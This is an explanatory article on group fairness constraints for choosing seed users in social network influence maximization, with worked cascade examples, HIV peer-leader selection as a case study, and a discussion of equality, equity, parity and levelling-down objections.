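# Group fairness constraints for social network algorithms: equality, equity, statistical parity, maximin and diversity

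## Background: groups in a network and how information spreads

In the study of social networks, a group fairness constraint is a condition on an algorithm that picks people out of a network. It is meant to stop the algorithm from leaving some groups with little or none of the benefit. Computer scientists have developed most of these constraints for the task of choosing a few people to receive information first, so that they pass it on to the rest. Platforms that recommend contacts or rank users face a similar problem.

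HIV prevention among homeless young people in the United States has become a standard test case for social network algorithms. *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera et al., 2020) puts HIV prevalence in this population at 2 to 11 per cent, up to ten times the rate among young people with stable housing. One response is to train some of these young people as peer leaders, who talk to their friends about condoms and HIV testing. The training takes a lot of staff time. *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering et al., 2016) describes a pilot in which eleven peer leaders attended a full day of training and then seven weekly sessions. An outreach team therefore has to choose whom to train. For example, it might be able to train 15 of the roughly 65 young people who use a drop-in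 centre.

Public health programmes usually choose the 15 people with the most friends. Wilder and colleagues tested this approach in a trial with 713 young people, comparing it with an algorithm's selection and with a control group that had no peer leaders. Risk behaviours fell significantly only in the group whose peer leaders the algorithm chose. The choice of people therefore seems to affect the overall result, and it also affects who gets the advice.

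### Networks, groups and seeds

A network is a set of people and the ties between them. At a drop-in centre, a tie means that two people regularly spend time together. Social workers find these ties by interview, which can take a week or more. Facebook friend lists cannot replace the interviews, because in the pilot studies for the trial some young people did not use Facebook, and many who did were not connected there with the people they met at the centre.

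A group is a set of people in the network who share an attribute such as gender, or who have dense ties to one another. Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, studied four real networks of 60 to 70 homeless young people, with records of each person's birth sex, gender identity, race and sexual orientation. Each attribute splits a network into two to six groups, and one person can belong to several groups at once, such as one by race and another by gender. Online, such records are often missing, and researchers may have to identify groups from the pattern of ties.

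The people who receive the information first are called seeds. The number of seeds, k, is the budget. Tsang and colleagues used a budget of 15 in their networks.

### A cascade worked by hand

To compare choices of seeds, researchers need a model of how information spreads, and most use the independent cascade. In this model, each person who has just received the information gets one chance to pass it to each neighbour who lacks it. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. The process stops when a step reaches nobody new.

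Suppose a network has six people. Ana has ties to Ben, Cal and Dee, Dee also has a tie to Eve, and Eve has a tie to Fay. Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee form one group, and Eve and Fay form the other. Ana is the only seed, and each attempt to pass on the information succeeds with probability p = 1/2. Ana tries her three friends and succeeds with Ben and Dee but not Cal. Ben has nobody left to tell, and Dee tries Eve and fails. The cascade ends with three people informed. Cal will never be informed because Ana, his only tie, had just one chance to tell him.

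Runs can end differently, so the model uses averages. Ben, Cal and Dee each hear the advice with probability 1/2. Eve hears it only if Dee hears it and passes it on, which has probability 1/4. Fay hears it with probability 1/8. Including Ana, the expected number of people informed is 1 + 3 × 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 2.875. This is the total reach of the seed set S, usually written σ(S).

The reach share of a group is the expected fraction of its members who are informed. For group C, it is σ_C(S)/|C|, where σ_C(S) is the expected number of people informed in the group and |C| is the group's size. Ana's group has a reach share of 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent. For Eve and Fay's group, it is 0.375/2, or just under 19 per cent.

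In real networks, ties form loops and a person can hear by several routes, so multiplying probabilities along a single chain no longer works. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, instead toss the coin for every tie in advance and keep only the ties that come up heads. A person hears the information exactly when a chain of kept ties connects them to a seed. A computer can repeat this thousands of times and average the number of people reached to closely estimate the true total reach.

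The value of p is less well supported. Wilder and colleagues had no data to estimate it, so they looked for seeds that would do nearly as well as possible at every value. Tsang and colleagues set p to 0.1 and found that changing it made little difference to their results.

### Choosing the best seeds

Kempe and colleagues gave the problem, known as influence maximization, its current form. Given a network, a spreading model and a budget k, the task is to find the k seeds with the largest total reach. Trying every possibility is impractical even at the drop-in centre, where there are about 200 trillion ways to pick 15 people out of 65. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance exactly in reasonable time.

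The greedy algorithm is a simple method that comes provably close to the largest possible reach. It starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the person who raises total reach the most, given the seeds already chosen, until the budget runs out. It works well because total reach is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding a seed to a set raises reach no more than adding the same seed to a smaller set contained in it. In symbols, σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T) whenever T contains all of S.

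In the six-person network, Eve as the only seed has a total reach of 2.5. If Ana is already a seed, adding Eve raises the total by only 1.375, because Ana might have informed some of the same people anyway. The advance coin tosses explain why having more earlier seeds never increases what a new seed adds. For any outcome of the tosses, a new seed adds the people connected to it by kept ties, minus those whom earlier seeds have already informed, and more earlier seeds can only make that subtraction larger. The same therefore holds for the average over all outcomes.

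If the greedy algorithm has placed some of its k seeds and its total reach is still below the best possible, adding all k seeds of the best set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those seeds alone must sum to at least the gap, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it or more. The greedy algorithm adds the person with the largest gain, so it does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the gap, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum is still missing. This is always less than 1/e, about 0.37, where e is the base of natural logarithms, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63 per cent. With 15 seeds, the minimum is just over 64 per cent.

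The general theorem behind the 63 per cent guarantee is older; Kempe and colleagues proved that total reach in the independent cascade is submodular, so the theorem applies. Estimating total reach by simulation lowers the guarantee slightly. The 63 per cent is a worst-case minimum, and in their experiments on large networks of scientific collaborators the greedy algorithm clearly outperformed picking the people with the most ties. The guarantee covers only total reach and sets no minimum for any particular group.

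### Why some groups miss out

Total reach counts everyone equally, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. A group of four can add at most four to the total, however badly its members need the advice. People with few ties are also at a disadvantage. When p is 0.1, a person with ten friends reaches two people on average, counting only themselves and their direct friends. A person whose one friend has no other ties reaches 1.1. If the network has enough well-connected people, all 15 seeds go to them and none to the isolated pair. Tsang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the homeless-youth networks, where the greedy algorithm often neglected the smaller groups.

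But in the six-person network, a budget of two seeds is enough to remove this neglect. After Ana, the greedy algorithm adds Eve (or Fay, who would do equally well), which raises the small group's reach share to 75 per cent, above the larger group's 69 per cent. Diminishing returns eventually push the algorithm towards people whom earlier seeds have not served, but a group can still be neglected if the budget runs out first.

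Even a group that gets a seed may benefit less from it than another group would. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (Du, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of three people. In the first group, everyone is connected to everyone else. The second consists of two friends and a loner. If a seed brings one unit of benefit to itself and to each neighbour, one seed in the first group yields an average of one unit per member. Seeding one of the two friends in the second group yields an average of two thirds of a unit, and the loner gets nothing.

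Homophily, the tendency of people to have ties with others like themselves, makes such differences common. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, simulated networks in which each newcomer prefers contacts who are already popular and, to an adjustable degree, similar to the newcomer. Their homophily scale runs from 0 (ties only to the other group) through 0.5 (no preference) to 1 (ties only within one's own group). With a minority of 20 per cent and no preference, the minority held its proportional share of ties. Between 0.5 and 1 it held less than its share and was underrepresented among the best-connected people. Its ability to gather ties was weakest at around 0.8. At 1 the shortfall disappeared, because minority members no longer competed with the majority for contacts. But a group with no outside ties receives information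 only if one of its own members is a seed.

Homophily hurts a minority because it lowers the chance that its members become seeds and slows the spread of information to them from majority seeds. In the simulations in *Information Access Equality on Network Generative Models* (2021), when few of the seeds came from the minority, access to information became less equal as homophily increased.

Choosing seeds for their many ties turns these differences into unequal access to information. In *Detecting and mitigating bias in algorithms used to disseminate information*, Sekara, Dotu and colleagues (2024) compared four common shortcuts for finding influential people with choosing seeds at random. In artificial networks of 10,000 people, 47 per cent of the population heard the information less often under all four shortcuts than under random seeding, and 43 per cent heard it more often under all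 four. In ten real social networks, up to 70 per cent heard it less often. A person's position in the network predicted with 97 per cent accuracy whether they would always hear it less often or always more often. The study used no group labels, so these figures describe poorly connected individuals, and the four shortcuts did not include the greedy algorithm. The figures apply to groups wherever one group has more than its share of poorly connected members, which homophily tends to cause.

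### Groups and individuals

Group fairness compares averages across groups. Individual fairness, as popularised by *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), requires similar treatment for people who are similar for the purpose at hand. An algorithm can satisfy a group condition and still be unfair to individuals. For example, if half of a group of ten is expected to receive a piece of information, five members may be certain to receive it while the other five have no chance.

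In networks, the individual version is usually based on each person's own probability of hearing. Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues (2019), in *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks*, proposed choosing seeds so that the lowest such probability is as high as possible. One of their examples, with names added, shows how hard it is to stop gaps from growing. Information passes only from Ida to Jon and from Jon to Kim and Lea, with probability p = 0.1 at each step. Ida already has it, so she and Jon have an average 55 per cent chance of hearing, while Kim and Lea each have 1 per cent. If one seed is added, Jon is the best choice both for total reach and for the person worst off, since Kim and Lea each rise to 10 per cent. But Ida and Jon are then certain to hear, and the gap between the two pairs widens from 54 points to 90. The rule does prevent a worse-off group from gaining nothing while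 others pull ahead, and Fish and colleagues proved that maximizing total reach does not prevent this.

An individual fairness standard has a practical advantage because it needs no group labels, but it cannot show whether the people left out are mostly of one race or sexual orientation. That question often matters in anti-discrimination law, notably under the American doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns whether one group's success rate under a policy is substantially worse than another's.

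### Five constraints

Farnadi, Babaki and Gendreau (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Fairness-Aware Influence Maximization*, set out four ways to compare groups: equality, equity, maximin and diversity. Tsang and colleagues had introduced maximin and diversity the year before. Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *FairSNA*, a survey of fairness in network analysis, also list statistical parity, which comes from the wider study of algorithmic fairness. All of these constraints apply to who receives the information, except equality, which applies to how the seeds are divided among groups.

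| Constraint | What it governs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Seeds | Each group's share of the seeds matches its share of the population. |
| Equity | Results | Each group's share of the people reached matches its share of the population, so that reach shares are equal. |
| Statistical parity | Results | The rate of a favourable outcome is the same in every group; for the spread of information this coincides with equity. |
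| Maximin | The minimum | The lowest reach share of any group is as high as the budget allows. |
| Diversity | A stand-alone standard | Each group does at least as well as it could alone, with a proportional number of seeds and only its internal ties. |

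## Equality: a proportional share of the seeds

Equality is the simplest of the five constraints, because a planner can satisfy it by counting. Farnadi and colleagues require each group's share of the seeds to match its share of the population, within a small tolerance. In symbols, |S ∩ C|/k ≈ |C|/|V|, where |S ∩ C| is the number of seeds in group C, k is the total number of seeds, |C| is the size of the group and |V| is the number of people in the network. At a drop-in centre with 65 young people and 15 places for peer leaders, a group of 13 makes up a fifth of the population and gets three places. Saxena and colleagues write the condition as an equal seed rate, which means that every group has the same ratio of seeds to members. At the centre, that rate is 15/65, or 23 per cent.

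Seeds come in whole numbers, so an exact match is usually impossible. If the centre has groups of 10, 20 and 35, their exact shares are about 2.3, 4.6 and 8.1 places. Farnadi and colleagues therefore let the number of seeds in a group differ from k|C|/|V| by at most a tolerance ε, where 0 ≤ ε < 1. A tolerance close to 1 always leaves a solution, here 2, 5 and 8 places, but a group of four, whose exact share is 0.92 of a place, may then get none. A small tolerance can rule out every solution. With 25 seeds and ε = 0.1, the values in their experiments, a group with 30 per cent of the population would, on a literal reading, need between 7.4 and 7.6 seeds, which no whole number satisfies. Tsang and colleagues use the same proportional number in their diversity constraint and round it up for every group. Rounding up does not work for a quota on actual places, because the three groups at the centre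 would get 3, 5 and 9 places, two more than the budget.

### The same share or the same number

Some papers define equality differently. *Influence Maximization with Fairness at Scale* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes it as each group getting the same number of seeds. The two definitions give the same result only when groups are equally large. Suppose a network has a group of 400 and a group of 100, and the budget is 20 seeds. Proportional shares are 16 and 4, a seed rate of 4 per cent in both groups. If each group gets 10 seeds instead, the rates become 2.5 and 10 per cent, so a member of the small group is four times as likely to be a seed. A planner might want that to compensate for a small group's weak position in the network, but it favours small groups and needs its own justification. Equal numbers can also be impossible, because a group of eight cannot fill ten places.

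Saxena and colleagues propose another variant for campaigns against misinformation, where the planner immunises people against a rumour. Each group's share of the immunised people would match its share of those the rumour would otherwise reach. This allocates immunisation by need instead of population size. It also loses one of equality's main advantages, because the planner has to predict how the rumour would spread.

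### The case for equality

A planner decides who gets a training place but has little control over whom the trained people talk to afterwards. Equality applies to the allocation of places. Farnadi and colleagues defend it on the ground that it guarantees an even distribution of resources and leaves each community responsible for passing the information on.

Anyone with a list of the seeds and their groups can check equality, so planners who disagree about p will still agree on whether it is met. Checking who the information eventually reaches requires a map of the ties and a value for p, which Wilder and colleagues could not estimate in the HIV trial.

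Being chosen as a seed can also be valuable in itself. Saxena and colleagues point out that early access to information or products can help people gain trust and become influencers, and that companies pay influencers on Instagram. In such cases, how seeds are divided among groups matters even if nothing spreads.

These practical points reflect an older distinction between procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made, and outcome (or distributive) fairness, which concerns who gets what. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls described cases of pure procedural justice, in which a just outcome is whatever a just process produces. Research on legal, medical and economic decisions has found that people accept unfavourable results more readily when they think the process was fair.

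Equality only partly fits the idea of procedural fairness, which in machine learning usually means judging everyone by the same criteria. It treats groups alike by giving each a proportional number of seeds, but filling these quotas often requires different criteria for each group. Parity seeding, a common method, picks the best-connected members of each group. If minority members have fewer ties, their threshold is lower, so a minority member with 20 friends may become a seed while a majority member with 30 does not.

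Lower thresholds do not always reduce total reach. *Inequality in graph algorithms* (Stoica, 2020) reports a simulated network of about 53,000 people with a minority of 18.6 per cent. Parity seeding reached more people than choosing the best-connected regardless of group, but only with more than 11,286 seeds. Stoica attributes the gain to minority seeds reaching communities that the other method leaves inactive. However, that many seeds is over a fifth of the network, and few campaigns have a budget of that size.

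### Equal places, unequal results

The main objection is that a group can get its full share of the seeds and still hear much less. A field experiment in Mali comes close to testing this, although it had a different purpose. In *Diffusion of Agricultural Information within Social Networks*, Beaman and Dillon (2017) trained four farmers in composting in each of 52 villages, aiming for about half of them to be women. Depending on the village, they picked the farmers at random, by number of ties, or from households with high betweenness, meaning those that lie on many of the shortest paths between other households. The trained farmers received wall calendars with composting instructions to pass on to other households.

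A month later, women were much less likely than men to have received a calendar. They had fewer ties and were further from the trained farmers, but distance explained only part of the difference. Average knowledge of composting was about the same under all three selection methods, but women knew less in the high-betweenness villages than in the others. Which farmers were trained therefore affected women, even though the planned split between men and women hardly changed. No village deliberately trained a larger share of women, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so would have closed the gap.

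Farnadi and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulations on 20 artificial networks of 500 people, built to resemble a Californian region with an obesity prevention programme. Whether they grouped people by gender, age or ethnicity, equality did poorly for the group with the lowest reach share, though still better than an algorithm that ignored groups.

Equal seed rates and equal outcomes can be incompatible, as the example from Du and colleagues shows. Group A has three mutual friends, and group B has two friends and a loner. One seed in each group makes the seed rates equal at one third but leaves mean outcomes of 1 and 2/3. Making the loner a seed as well raises group B's mean to 1, but its seed rate is then two thirds, twice that of group A.

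No other choice of one or more seeds gives the groups both equal seed rates and equal outcomes. Let a be the number of seeds in group A, b the number among the two friends and c the number (0 or 1) for the loner. Each seed in group A gives all three members one unit of benefit, so the group's mean outcome is a. Seeding one of the two friends benefits both of them, and seeding the loner benefits only the loner, so group B's mean is (2b + c)/3. Equal seed rates require a = b + c, and equal outcomes require 3a = 2b + c. Substituting the first equation into the second gives b + 2c = 0, which holds only when there are no seeds.

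### The allocation part and the structural part

Du and colleagues extend the example to large random networks. In their model a seed gains β, and everyone gains γ for each friend who is a seed. Benefits don't spread beyond a seed's friends. They add up without limit, so a person's outcome is a score, not a probability. Two members of group A are friends with probability p_A, two members of group B with probability p_B, and a member of A and a member of B with probability q. The planner picks seeds without looking at who is friends with whom, for example at random within each group.

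Write π_A and π_B for the seed rates and μ_A and μ_B for the mean outcomes. If each group has m members, the expected gap is

μ_A − μ_B = κ₁(π_A − π_B) + κ₂π_B,

with κ₁ = β + γ[(m − 1)p_A − mq] and κ₂ = γ(m − 1)(p_A − p_B).

The κ₁ term is the allocation part, which comes from unequal seed rates and vanishes under equality. The κ₂ term is the structural part. It comes from group A's denser ties, and equality does not remove it.

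In one of their settings, two groups of 500 split 100 seeds equally, so the seed rate is 10 per cent in each. The tie probabilities are p_A = 0.06, p_B = 0.02 and q = 0.005, and the gains are β = 1 and γ = 0.3. On average, a member of group A has 30 friends in their own group and a member of group B has 10, while both have 2.5 in the other group. A member of A therefore has about 3.2 friends who are seeds, and a member of B about 1.2. Including the direct gains, the mean outcomes are 1.07 for A and 0.47 for B, a gap of 0.60.

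Du and colleagues proved that this gap is also a minimum. When seed rates are equal and the planner ignores the ties, the expected gap cannot be smaller than γ(m − 1)(p_A − p_B)k/n, where n is the size of the network. Closing the gap in this setting would require unequal seed rates, with group B's rate 9.6 percentage points higher than group A's. Group B would then get 74 of the 100 seeds and group A would get 26. Simulations agreed closely with the formula. When seeds were chosen at random within each group, the average gap was 0.586 at equal rates and 0.291 when the rates could differ by five points.

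The direction of the correction depends on the ties between groups. If most people's friends are in the other group, a seed in A mainly benefits B, and the planner has to move seeds to A to help B. The correction also depends on how people benefit from seeds. If the benefit depends on the fraction of a person's friends who are seeds rather than their number, equal seed rates give everyone with at least one friend the same expected exposure, and the structural part comes only from people with no friends. In the simulations, the gap then shrank to about 0.001. The objection to equality is therefore strongest for things that work better the more friends have them, and much weaker where only the fraction of friends matters.

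### Different people within the same quotas

The minimum gap applies only to a planner who ignores the ties between people. A planner who can see the network can keep equal seed rates but choose different people, considering where each person's ties lead as well as how many there are. If a member of group B has 20 friends who are all in group A, making that person a seed mostly helps A. Choosing another member with 15 friends in group B does more for B, though a ranking by number of friends would put that person lower.

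Du and colleagues based a selection method on this idea. It starts from the best-connected people in each group and calculates how much each candidate would widen or narrow the gap. It then penalizes candidates who would widen the gap and swaps people within each group until the gap is almost zero or cannot shrink further.

The largest test used Pokec, a Slovak social network, with data on 1.63 million users, their gender and their 22.3 million friendships. The seed budget was 1 per cent of users, and men and women were seeded at rates as close to equal as whole numbers allow. When the seeds were the best-connected users of each gender, the modelled outcomes for men and women differed by 0.100, roughly an eighth of the average benefit per user. Swapping seeds within the quotas cut the gap to less than a millionth and kept 99.14 per cent of the total benefit. Drawing the seeds at random within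 the same quotas also left a small gap of 0.006, but kept only 12 per cent of the total.

Results on smaller networks varied more. In every row of the table, the seed rates are equal or nearly equal, and the swaps reduced the gap to below 0.001.

| Network | Groups | Gap with the best-connected seeds | Total benefit kept after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec, 1.63 million users | Gender | 0.100 | 99.14% |
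| Amherst41, 2,032 Facebook users | Gender | 0.218 | 99.8% |
| BlogCatalog, 1,813 users | Two communities | 0.402 | More than 90% |
| Flickr, 1,771 users | Two communities | 0.636 | More than 90% |
| Synthetic, 1,000 people | One dense and one sparse half | 0.567 | 66.4% |

In the synthetic network of the last row, each newcomer to the dense half formed four ties and each newcomer to the sparse half formed one, with few ties between the halves. The reported totals imply that the dense half's mean outcome fell from about 0.93 to 0.43, while the sparse half's rose only from about 0.36 to 0.43. The gap therefore closed mostly because the dense half lost benefit. In the random networks with two groups of 500, no choice of seeds at equal seed rates closed the gap, and the smallest possible gap averaged 0.130.

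The Pokec result is encouraging for equality, but the two genders there started from fairly similar positions. The benefits are also modelled, because Du and colleagues set the gain from each friend at 0.3 and did not measure it in a real campaign.

### When information travels further

In the independent cascade model, information can travel many steps, and a person who has already heard it gains nothing from hearing it again. Du and colleagues also tested equality under this model. They chose the best-connected members of each group as seeds and varied only how many seeds each group got. They compared the smallest gap between groups in the share of people reached when seed rates could differ by at most one percentage point with the smallest gap when they could differ by up to 50 points.

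With p = 0.01, near-equal seed rates left a gap of at most about two percentage points on all four networks tested. Few people pass anything on at that level, so the share of a group that is reached stays close to its seed rate. With p = 0.05, the gap at near-equal rates was 39 points on the random two-group networks, 14 on Flickr, 7 on the networks with a dense and a sparse half, and 1 on BlogCatalog. Allowing unequal rates reduced the gap to less than 1 point on the networks with a dense and a sparse half, but only to 24 points on the random two-group networks.

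The likely reason is a tipping point. When p is 0.05, someone with 30 friends in the same group passes the information to 1.5 of them on average, so a cascade in the dense group can keep going. Someone with 10 such friends passes it to only 0.5 on average, so the cascade soon dies out. At p = 0.01, it dies out in both groups. So whether equality is enough can depend on p, the probability that planners find hardest to estimate.

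The cascade test changed the quotas but did not swap people within them, so it does not show whether swaps like those on Pokec would also work in a cascade. Such swaps would be harder to calculate because two seeds in a cascade may reach the same people, so their contributions cannot simply be added.

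## Equity and statistical parity: the same reach share in every group

When seeds are split in proportion to group size, the share of each group that hears the information still depends on the network. A planner who cares mainly about who hears it can instead require that the same share of every group does. Feng and Cautis illustrate this with a network in which 70 per cent of the users are men. After a fair campaign, 70 per cent of the people who have heard the information are also men. If 200 of 1,000 users hear it, they include 140 of the 700 men and 60 of the 300 women, or 20 per cent of each group.

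Farnadi and colleagues call this condition equity. For every group C, they require

σ_C(S)/σ(S) ≈ |C|/|V|,

so that the group's share of the people who hear matches its share of the population. The planner may divide the seeds in any way that achieves this. A poorly connected group may therefore get far more than its proportional number, as in the random networks of Du and colleagues, where the sparser half needed 74 of the 100 seeds.

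### One condition under two names

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, comes from the study of algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about people. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of university admissions, where a model satisfies statistical parity if it accepts the same proportion of applicants from every group. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | C) is the same for every group C, where Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision.

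When information spreads, the favourable outcome is hearing it. The chance that a randomly picked member of group C hears is the average of the members' individual chances, which is the group's reach share. Statistical parity for spread therefore requires equal reach shares. Two lines of algebra show that equity does too:

- If σ_C/σ = |C|/|V| for every group, multiplying both sides by σ/|C| gives σ_C/|C| = σ/|V|, which is the same number for every group.
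- If every group has the same reach share r, then σ_C = r|C|. Adding up the groups gives σ = r|V|, and dividing gives σ_C/σ = |C|/|V|.

The second line assumes that each person belongs to exactly one group. Suppose three people hear with probabilities 1, 0 and 1, and the first two form one group while the last two form another. Both reach shares are 50 per cent, so parity holds. But each group contains two thirds of the people and only half of those who hear, so equity fails. This mismatch cannot arise if at least one attribute, such as gender, sorts everyone into separate groups.

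Feng and Cautis treat equity and demographic parity as the same thing, as do Becker, D'Angelo and Ghobadi (2023) in *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization*. Saxena and colleagues list them separately because they apply statistical parity to recommended links, where the favourable outcome is a recommendation.

Statistical parity compares whole groups, regardless of what their members need. Dong and colleagues also describe equality of opportunity, which compares only the people who merit the favourable outcome, such as qualified applicants. For a job advertisement, the equivalent would compare reach shares among people looking for work. Two groups can have the same overall reach share even when the advertisement reaches a much smaller share of job seekers in one of them.

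### Why exact parity is often impossible

Seeds are whole people, so there may be no choice of seeds that gives every group the same reach share. Becker and colleagues give a minimal example with two people, each a group of their own, joined by a tie that passes information on with probability 3/4. The planner can seed only one of them. That person hears for certain, and the other hears with probability 3/4. The two have equal chances only if the planner seeds no one.

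The network of Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee, Eve and Fay has the same problem. With p = 1/2 and one seed, the options are:

| Seed | Reach share, Ana's group | Reach share, Eve's group | Gap in points | Total reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62.5% | 18.8% | 43.8 | 2.875 |
| Ben or Cal | 50% | 9.4% | 40.6 | 2.19 |
| Dee | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 | 2.75 |
| Eve | 25% | 75% | 50 | 2.5 |
| Fay | 12.5% | 75% | 62.5 | 2 |

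No single seed gives exact parity, and neither does any of the 15 possible pairs. The pair that comes closest is Ana and Eve, with a gap of about 6 points.

Near-equal reach shares are easier to achieve with larger groups than with very small ones, because one seed changes a larger group's share by less. When Becker and colleagues treated every person in their random networks as a separate group, their methods reached nobody under exact parity, even though the methods could draw seeds by lottery and needed parity only on average.

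### How large a gap to tolerate

The usual remedy is to allow a small gap between groups. *Fair Influence Maximization* (Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues, 2020) defines approximate parity as |u_C − u_D| ≤ δ for every pair of groups, where u is the reach share and δ is the tolerance. The result can be very sensitive to δ. With one seed in the six-person network, a tolerance of 12 percentage points allows only seeding nobody, while 13 points allows seeding Dee, for a total reach of 2.75. Seeding Ana instead requires a tolerance of 44 points and raises total reach only to 2.875.

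Ali, Babaei and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Time-Critical Influence Maximization in Social Networks*, penalize the gap instead of limiting it. The planner maximizes total reach minus γ times the largest gap, where γ converts the gap into a number of people. In the six-person network, Ana's total reach is 0.125 higher than Dee's, but her gap is 0.3125 wider, so Dee is the better choice once γ exceeds 0.4. Seeding nobody becomes best only when γ exceeds 22. The penalty avoids the sudden jumps of a fixed tolerance, but it doesn't guarantee any maximum gap.

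A planner also has to decide how to measure the gap. Suppose a group of 100 has a reach share of 6 per cent and a group of 10 has a reach share of 2 per cent. Members of the small group are only a third as likely to hear, but the difference in shares is 4 points, which a five-point tolerance allows. Farnadi and colleagues measure the gap in numbers of people, which also makes it look small. The small group should have 0.56 of the 6.2 people who hear but has only 0.2, a shortfall of about a third of a person.

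Relative measures show this. One of the tolerances in Becker and colleagues requires each reach share to be at least β times every other. Feng and Cautis divide the standard deviation of the reach shares by their average, which gives 0.5 both here and for shares of 60 and 20 per cent. In a large network with few seeds, most reach shares are only a few per cent, so a relative measure is safer. At a drop-in centre with 15 seeds for 65 people, a difference in percentage points is easier to understand and less likely to mislead.

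### Equal shares by a deadline

Two groups can have equal reach shares even though one hears the news much earlier, which matters for a job vacancy with a closing date. Ali and colleagues therefore count only the people who hear within τ steps of the cascade, and require equal reach shares by that deadline.

Their example is a network of 38 people in groups of 26 and 12, with p = 0.7 and two seeds. They compared the seeds that maximize total reach to those chosen by a method that rewards gains in groups with low reach. Each cell gives the share of the larger group reached, then the share of the smaller group.

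| Deadline | Seeds with the largest total reach | Seeds that balance the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 16% | 33% / 27% |
| 4 steps | 44% / 8% | 26% / 22% |
| 2 steps | 36% / 0% | 22% / 18% |

Ali and colleagues conclude that tighter deadlines make the disparity worse. Their measure, the difference between the groups' reach shares, rises only from 32 to 36 points and then stays there. The ratio changes far more, with the smaller group's reach share falling from a third of the larger group's to zero. The pair of seeds that best balances the groups at four steps also differs from the pair chosen at the other two deadlines, so seeds that are fair in the long run may not be fair by an earlier deadline.

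The gap between groups can be large even with a generous deadline. In a simulated network of 500 people, Ali and colleagues gave any two members of the same group a 2.5 per cent chance of being friends. Members of the larger group, which had 350 people, therefore had about nine friends in their own group, while members of the smaller group had about four. With 30 seeds, p = 0.05 and a deadline of 20 steps, the seeds chosen for total reach reached 30 per cent of the larger group and 2 per cent of the smaller group.

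Ali and colleagues also study the reverse problem, in which the planner fixes a quota Q, such as 40 per cent, and looks for the fewest seeds that bring every group up to it by the deadline. The gap between any two groups' reach shares then cannot exceed 1 − Q. A quota of 40 per cent still allows a gap of 60 points, so it does more to protect the lowest group than to equalise the groups.

### A guarantee or a goal

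Most work on fair spread tries to maximize fairness, usually by raising the lowest reach share. Becker and colleagues argue that fairness should be a guarantee instead. In their example, groups C and D can have reach shares of 0.5 and 1, or 0.499 each. A planner who maximizes the lowest share must choose the first outcome, although many people would call the second fairer. Becker and colleagues propose that the user set the permitted gap between the groups' shares in advance and the algorithm find the largest total reach within it.

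This is an advantage for a public body, which can announce a standard and let others check whether it has kept to it. But a planner who sets the standard without studying the network may choose one that is too strict. In the six-person network, the only way to keep the gap within 12 points is to seed nobody. It would be more sensible to calculate the total reach at several tolerances before committing to one.

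The example is also awkward because both groups have a lower reach share in the outcome that Becker and colleagues suggest many would find fairer. C's share falls by a tenth of a percentage point and D's by about 50 points.

### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the general problem in *Equality and Priority* (1997). If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, even when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. This is known as the levelling-down objection. Rahmattalabi and colleagues connect it to monotonicity, a principle from welfare economics, and prove that parity violates it. Monotonicity requires a planner to prefer an outcome that gives some group more and no group less.

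The proof uses a network with two groups of 102 people, A and B, and no ties between them. The planner has two seeds, and information passes along each tie with probability p = 1/2. In group A, one central person has a tie to each of the other 101, who have no other ties. In group B, one central person has ties to 51 others in the same way, and the remaining 50 people have no ties at all. If both central people are seeds, an average of 51.5 people hear in A and 26.5 in B, which violates exact parity. The best the planner can do under parity is to keep B's central person as a seed and move A's seed to someone at the edge, who has to pass the information through the centre. Then an average of 26.5 people hear in each group, which is 25 fewer in A and no more in B.

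A tolerance of 25 points between the groups' reach shares would allow both central seeds here, but Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that for every tolerance below 100 points, the same problem occurs in some network. One example has two groups of 100 people, p = 0.2 and a tolerance of 5 points. Group A again has one central person, who can also pass information to two people in group B. Nobody in B has any other ties. With two seeds, the largest total reach comes from seeding A's central person and one of the isolated people in B, which gives reach shares of 20.8 and 1.4 per cent. The tolerance rules out seeding the central person. The best remaining choice is someone at the edge of A and the same person in B, which gives 5.1 and 1.1 per cent, so both groups are worse off.

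These networks are deliberately extreme, in that the planner can't reach many more people through anyone in group B. When moving seeds can help the group with the lower reach share, parity trades reach in one group for reach in the other. In the 38-person example without a deadline, balancing the groups means that about 1.3 more people hear in the smaller group and 3.9 fewer in the larger one. That trade may or may not be worthwhile, but it isn't levelling down. Parity levels down when some other choice of seeds would reach at least as many people in every group and more in one.

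Penalizing the gap between groups, as Ali and colleagues do, makes levelling down less likely. In the network with two groups of 102, a planner would give up A's central person only if the penalty for each percentage point of gap outweighed reaching about one more person. Minimum quotas avoid the problem. Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that any constraint consisting only of minimum reach shares satisfies monotonicity, because if an outcome meets every minimum, so does any outcome that leaves no group worse off. However, minimums do not directly limit how far one group's reach share can exceed another's.

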